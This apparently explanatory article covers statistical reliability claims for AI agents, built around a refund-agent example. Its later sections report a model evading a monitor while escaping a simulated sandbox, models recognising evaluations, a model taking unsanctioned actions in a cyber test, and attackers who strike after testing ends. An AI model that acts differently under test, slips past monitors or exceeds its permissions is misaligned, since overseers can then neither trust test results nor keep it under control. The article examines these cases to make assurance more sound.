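| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

The shop can also work backwards to find how many test runs it needs. To establish with 95% confidence that it has a 95% chance of no failures at all, it needs about 58 test runs without a failure for every request it expects. For 1,000 requests, that is about 58,000 runs. A shop that can't do that many has to limit the damage from failures instead, for example by capping the refunds the agent can pay without approval.

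The exposure must be in the same unit as the failure rate. The refund agent usually makes five tool calls per request, so 1,000 tool calls amount to about 200 requests.

The risk of a wrong approval also accumulates when a company approves many kinds of action separately. Taneja and Weber calculate that if a company makes 100 separate approvals, each at 95% confidence, and every failure rate is right at the limit, about five approvals will be wrong. Fewer will be wrong if some of the rates are well below the limit. To keep the chance of any wrong approval below 5% even in the worst case, the company would need 1,517 clean runs for each kind of action instead of 598.

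### Attempts that build on earlier ones

The exposure formula assumes each attempt starts from the beginning. An impostor who passes the identity check today but fails to get a refund may be able to continue from that point tomorrow.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for dangerous tasks that consist of several milestones. Testers start the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone and check whether it passes. Success on these tasks is the harmful outcome, so a clean record is one in which the agent never passes a milestone.

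In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so an agent that passes two milestones and fails the third has used three attempts. The testers want to be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support this claim for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact, computer-assisted bound. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same results support the claim for only ten attempts.

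The difference arises because, with full resets, the agent needs four successes in a row to finish. Forty failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 0.025. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Such a run could end at any of B − 3 points in B attempts, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which reaches 1% at 169 attempts.

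An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. At 8.8% per attempt, it has a 0.8% chance of finishing within ten attempts and a 1.2% chance within eleven, and it would almost certainly finish within 169. To support the claim for 169 attempts without resets, the testers would need roughly 190 failed attempts at each milestone instead of ten.

By the paper's general formula, a single checkpoint that saves the agent's progress after the second milestone cuts the guaranteed number of attempts from 169 to 20. The shop can use this in its favour by closing a case after a failed identity check, so that the next attempt starts from nothing.

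All these figures depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher in deployment than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this. An agent that reached the third milestone by itself may have found a password on the way that the prepared state didn't include, which could make the next milestone easier to pass.

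It isn't enough for this to hold on average. Suppose the agent has working credentials in 8.8% of its campaigns and passes every milestone in those, but passes none in the rest. Its average success rate at each milestone is still 8.8%, but its chance of passing all four in four attempts is 8.8% instead of 0.006%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-milestone version of this example.

### Longer tasks

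Results on short requests may not carry over to long ones. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran each model three times per task in each of two scaffolds, with 23,392 runs completed.

In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. A score that gives partial credit fell much more in coding, from 0.90 to 0.44, than in document processing, from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for coding tasks of similar length, so the number of steps may matter more than the time a person would take.

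The ranking of models changed too. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but dropped to 66.7% on the longest, well behind three other models. A company that chose its agent by its results on short tasks would have picked the wrong one for long tasks.

Some of the decline may come from the set-up. The test software stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or 70 steps, and long tasks are more likely to reach those limits.

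#### Success rates and consistency

The paper defines its main measure as pass^k, but its results tables give the success rate for a single run, so they show consistency only indirectly. Pass^3 can't be higher than the success rate, so the average model would pass at most 52.1% of the longest tasks three times in a row.

Khanal and colleagues also report a "variance amplification factor", which compares the spread of success rates across long tasks with the spread across short ones. They conclude that a high factor indicates a capable model. But the factor mostly follows from the success rate M, because the variance of pass-or-fail results depends on M(1 − M). For Qwen3 32B, the success rate fell from 72.7% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 48.8% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would increase M(1 − M) by a factor of 1.26, which matches the factor reported for the model.

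#### Whether errors are independent

Khanal and colleagues argue that success rates fall faster with task length than they would if errors were independent. They treat a long task as four short ones in a row, so a model that succeeds on short tasks with probability p should succeed on long ones with probability p⁴. For Qwen3 30B, the predicted success rate on long tasks was 33.0%, but the actual rate was 22.2%.

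The other models don't support a general rule. Applying the same formula to the published success rates shows that eight of the ten models did better than predicted on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was predicted to solve 29.5% of these tasks but solved 62.6%. The paper's other example, Mistral Nemo, did worse than predicted on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes but better on the longer ones.

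The paper's explanation is also doubtful. It attributes the steep decline to errors correlated across steps. But if a task needs every step to be right, correlated errors make success more likely than independent errors at the same rate would, because they concentrate the failures in fewer runs. If each of ten steps fails 10% of the time, 35% of runs have no errors when the errors are independent, compared with 90% when they all fall in the same runs. An agent's inability to recover from mistakes could still cause a steep decline, but so could harder steps in the longer tasks.

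The shop therefore can't use results on simple refunds to calculate how its agent will do on long disputes about several orders. It has to test the agent on disputes of that length.

### Test records that people have filtered

Companies often have a person approve each of an agent's actions until the agent has built up a clean record. Taneja and Weber point out that this record measures the failure rate under review, but the company needs to know the rate without review. If the shop's agent proposes a wrong refund in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches nine in ten of them, 0.2% of cases end in a wrong payment during review, and 2% will after the reviewer leaves.

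Counting every rejected proposal as a failure would help. But reviewers miss some errors, and the log can't show what the agent would have done next if nobody had stopped it. Taneja and Weber know of no way to solve these problems using the approval log alone.

Taneja and Weber's own promotion rule also has a weakness. It requires a fixed number of approvals in a row and restarts the count after each rejection. For a failure-rate limit of 0.5%, that number is 598, and an agent that fails exactly 0.5% of the time will reach it after 3,807 approvals on average. They present this long wait as the rule's drawback. But an agent whose failure rate is above the limit will also qualify eventually if it can keep restarting the count, so the 95% confidence applies only to its first attempt.

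### Opponents who wait for the test to end

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) considers an attacker who controls some of what an agent reads, such as emails or search results. The attacker waits until the agent has passed its safety test before acting. Because the test results are the same with or without this attacker, no analysis of them can reveal the threat. Some car makers similarly used software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

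If the agent handles H requests after the test without further checks, the attacker can cause at least this many extra failures on average:

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Here v is the failure rate under attack, p is the rate without an attack, and 1 − γ is the minimum probability that an unattacked agent passes the test. With 1,000 requests, a failure rate of 50% under attack and zero otherwise, and a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives 475 failures. The number of test runs doesn't appear in the formula. More runs would estimate p more precisely, but the damage depends on v, which the test didn't measure.

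Singh tried this on a simulated banking agent that used GPT-4.1 mini. In each of 48 trials, the agent passed its test and then received the same four tasks with and without an attack. Despite passing the test, it broke a security rule in 96 of the 192 attacked tasks (50%), but in none of the 191 completed tasks without an attack. Newer models may resist such attacks much better, so the 50% is not a forecast for them.

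The attacker has to know roughly when testing is over. In another experiment, Singh gave a language model only unreliable hints about this. During the test, the model's average estimate of the chance that testing had ended was 7%. Afterwards, it was 74%.

Checking the agent after deployment helps. Singh built a monitor that permanently stops the agent once violations accumulate too far above a set rate. It reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks and raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack. Much of the reduction came from the agent completing only about 12 of the 24 tasks on average. At the original rate, those 12 tasks would have produced about six violations.

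A monitor also has to recognise violations, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Ordinary users also adapt to an agent, though they don't plan around its tests. If the agent pays anyone who says a parcel never arrived, more people will say so. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which proposes error budgets for agents, lists this kind of feedback as an open problem, because an agent's behaviour can change the requests it receives after the audit.

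#### The choice of denominator

Readers judging exposure from a published rate also need to know which runs it counts, because the choice can change the figure considerably. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox. When the model tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is more useful for judging the monitor, and the 16% figure for predicting how often such an instruction would lead to an undetected escape.

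### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in another AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The test was part of the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技 also reports the result. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and neither would show that it behaved differently as a result.

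Anthropic's audit comes closer to answering that question. It used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge looked for cases where awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

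Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that a deceptive model could behave well during a test it has recognised and differently once deployed. But suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

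Testers can't simply discard such runs as artificial. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But Anthropic notes that the test ran without the cyber safeguards on its general-release models, so the rate of nine in 43 doesn't describe what ordinary customers would see.

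#### Why more runs don't remove the bias

Suppose the refund agent pays 2% of impostors when it believes a request is genuine, and none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but never in deployment, its failure rate is 0.08% in testing and 2% in deployment. It would have a 79% chance of completing 299 test runs without a failure, and that result would appear to rule out any failure rate above 1%. Running 100,000 tests would give the shop a very precise estimate of 0.08%, but the rate in deployment would still be 25 times higher.

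In general, the average squared error of an estimate from N independent runs is

bias² + variance/N

Repeating the test reduces only the second term. The same is true of a missing attacker, a reviewer who catches mistakes, and leaked answers.

Testers have to change the conditions to learn about the bias. They could write an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of each request, or replay real requests from the shop's records, and compare the failure rates. A large difference would show that the artificial test is misleading. Similar rates would be reassuring, but the model might still have recognised both versions as tests.

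### A model claim

Suppose the shop tests its agent once on each of 299 different impostor requests and finds no wrongful payment. It could report the result like this:

| Part of the claim | What the shop states |
|---|---|
| Agent | The 1 December 2026 release of the refund agent, with a named and dated model version and a list of its instructions, tools and payment limits |
| Task population | Refund requests from impostors, drawn at random from the fraud attempts in the shop's records |
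| Test | 299 different requests, one run each, between 7 and 18 December 2026, with no runs left out |
| Failure | Any payment to someone other than the account holder, according to the payment database |
| Result | No failures, so the failure rate is below 1.0% at 95% confidence |
| Assumed dependence | The requests are independent draws, and an impostor who fails has to start a new case from nothing |
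| Exposure | About 200 such requests a year. At a rate of 1.0%, this means two wrongful payments a year on average and an 87% chance of at least one |
| Not covered | Impostors who change their methods after studying the agent, and any change in behaviour when the agent suspects a test |
| End of validity | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools, payment limits or identity check change, or after a sixth wrongful payment within a year |

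The last condition allows several wrongful payments because a single one wouldn't contradict the claim, though the shop should still investigate the first. At a failure rate of 1.0%, the chance of six or more wrongful payments in a year is less than 2%.

The shop could instead use the same data to announce, "In hundreds of tests, our agent has never paid an impostor." This is true and sounds better, but it would also be true if the shop had run ten requests 30 times each. In that case, if the request alone determines the outcome, the failure rate for other requests could be as high as 25.9%. The statement would also remain true after the shop replaced the model, although the tests would no longer apply to the agent in use.

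The detailed claim is less flattering because it means a wrongful payment within a year is quite possible, but a manager can use it to make a decision. Two mistaken $60 refunds a year may be acceptable, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable for an agent that can send $60,000.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

A standard format would make such claims easier to compare. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose one for financial firms. Each Profile covers a single deployment, including its model version, scaffold, tools, access rights and responsible owner. A vendor's test of the same product can serve as evidence but can't replace the Profile, because a copy with read-only access carries different risks from one that can move money.

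The claim in a Profile has four parts: how independently the agent works, where it may operate, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Independence has five tiers, from T0 for an agent that can only read and suggest to T4 for one that acts without approval at the time of the action. A refund agent that handles whole requests but asks a person when it is unsure would be T3. The Profile also includes the evidence, minimum standards, how long the claim is valid, and a list of changes that void it.

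Each part of the claim can turn out to be false. For example, if a bank says a person reviews the agent's actions, but the approval logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the claim about independence fails. Failing a minimum safety standard blocks the Profile even if the agent's average performance is high.

A Profile can rest on one of three levels of evidence. At the first, the firm compiles the Profile from its own records. The second requires tests of the deployment in its own environment, and the third requires a qualified outside assessor to run the same tests. A first-level Profile may contain no new test results, so a reader should check a Profile's level before relying on it.

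The format also covers one kind of dependence between agents that testing each agent separately would miss. Some banks build many agents on one shared platform, where a single faulty access setting could affect all of them. Hsu and colleagues would give the platform its own Profile. If the platform breached that Profile's limits, the Profiles of all the agents that rely on it would become void.

The four-part claim has no separate entries for the number of runs, the assumed dependence or the exposure, so the shop would have to include these in the evidence. The shop could also borrow from *SimVerity* (2026), which checks whether success in simulation carries over to physical deployment. Its results card shows all the counts and ends with a verdict of clear, abstain or escalate. "Abstain" lets testers report that the evidence isn't good enough to decide, which a pass or fail doesn't allow.

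The Agent Reliability Profile is still a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026, and has no record of field use. No one knows yet whether two firms would describe the same agent the same way, or whether agents with a Profile cause fewer incidents than agents without one.
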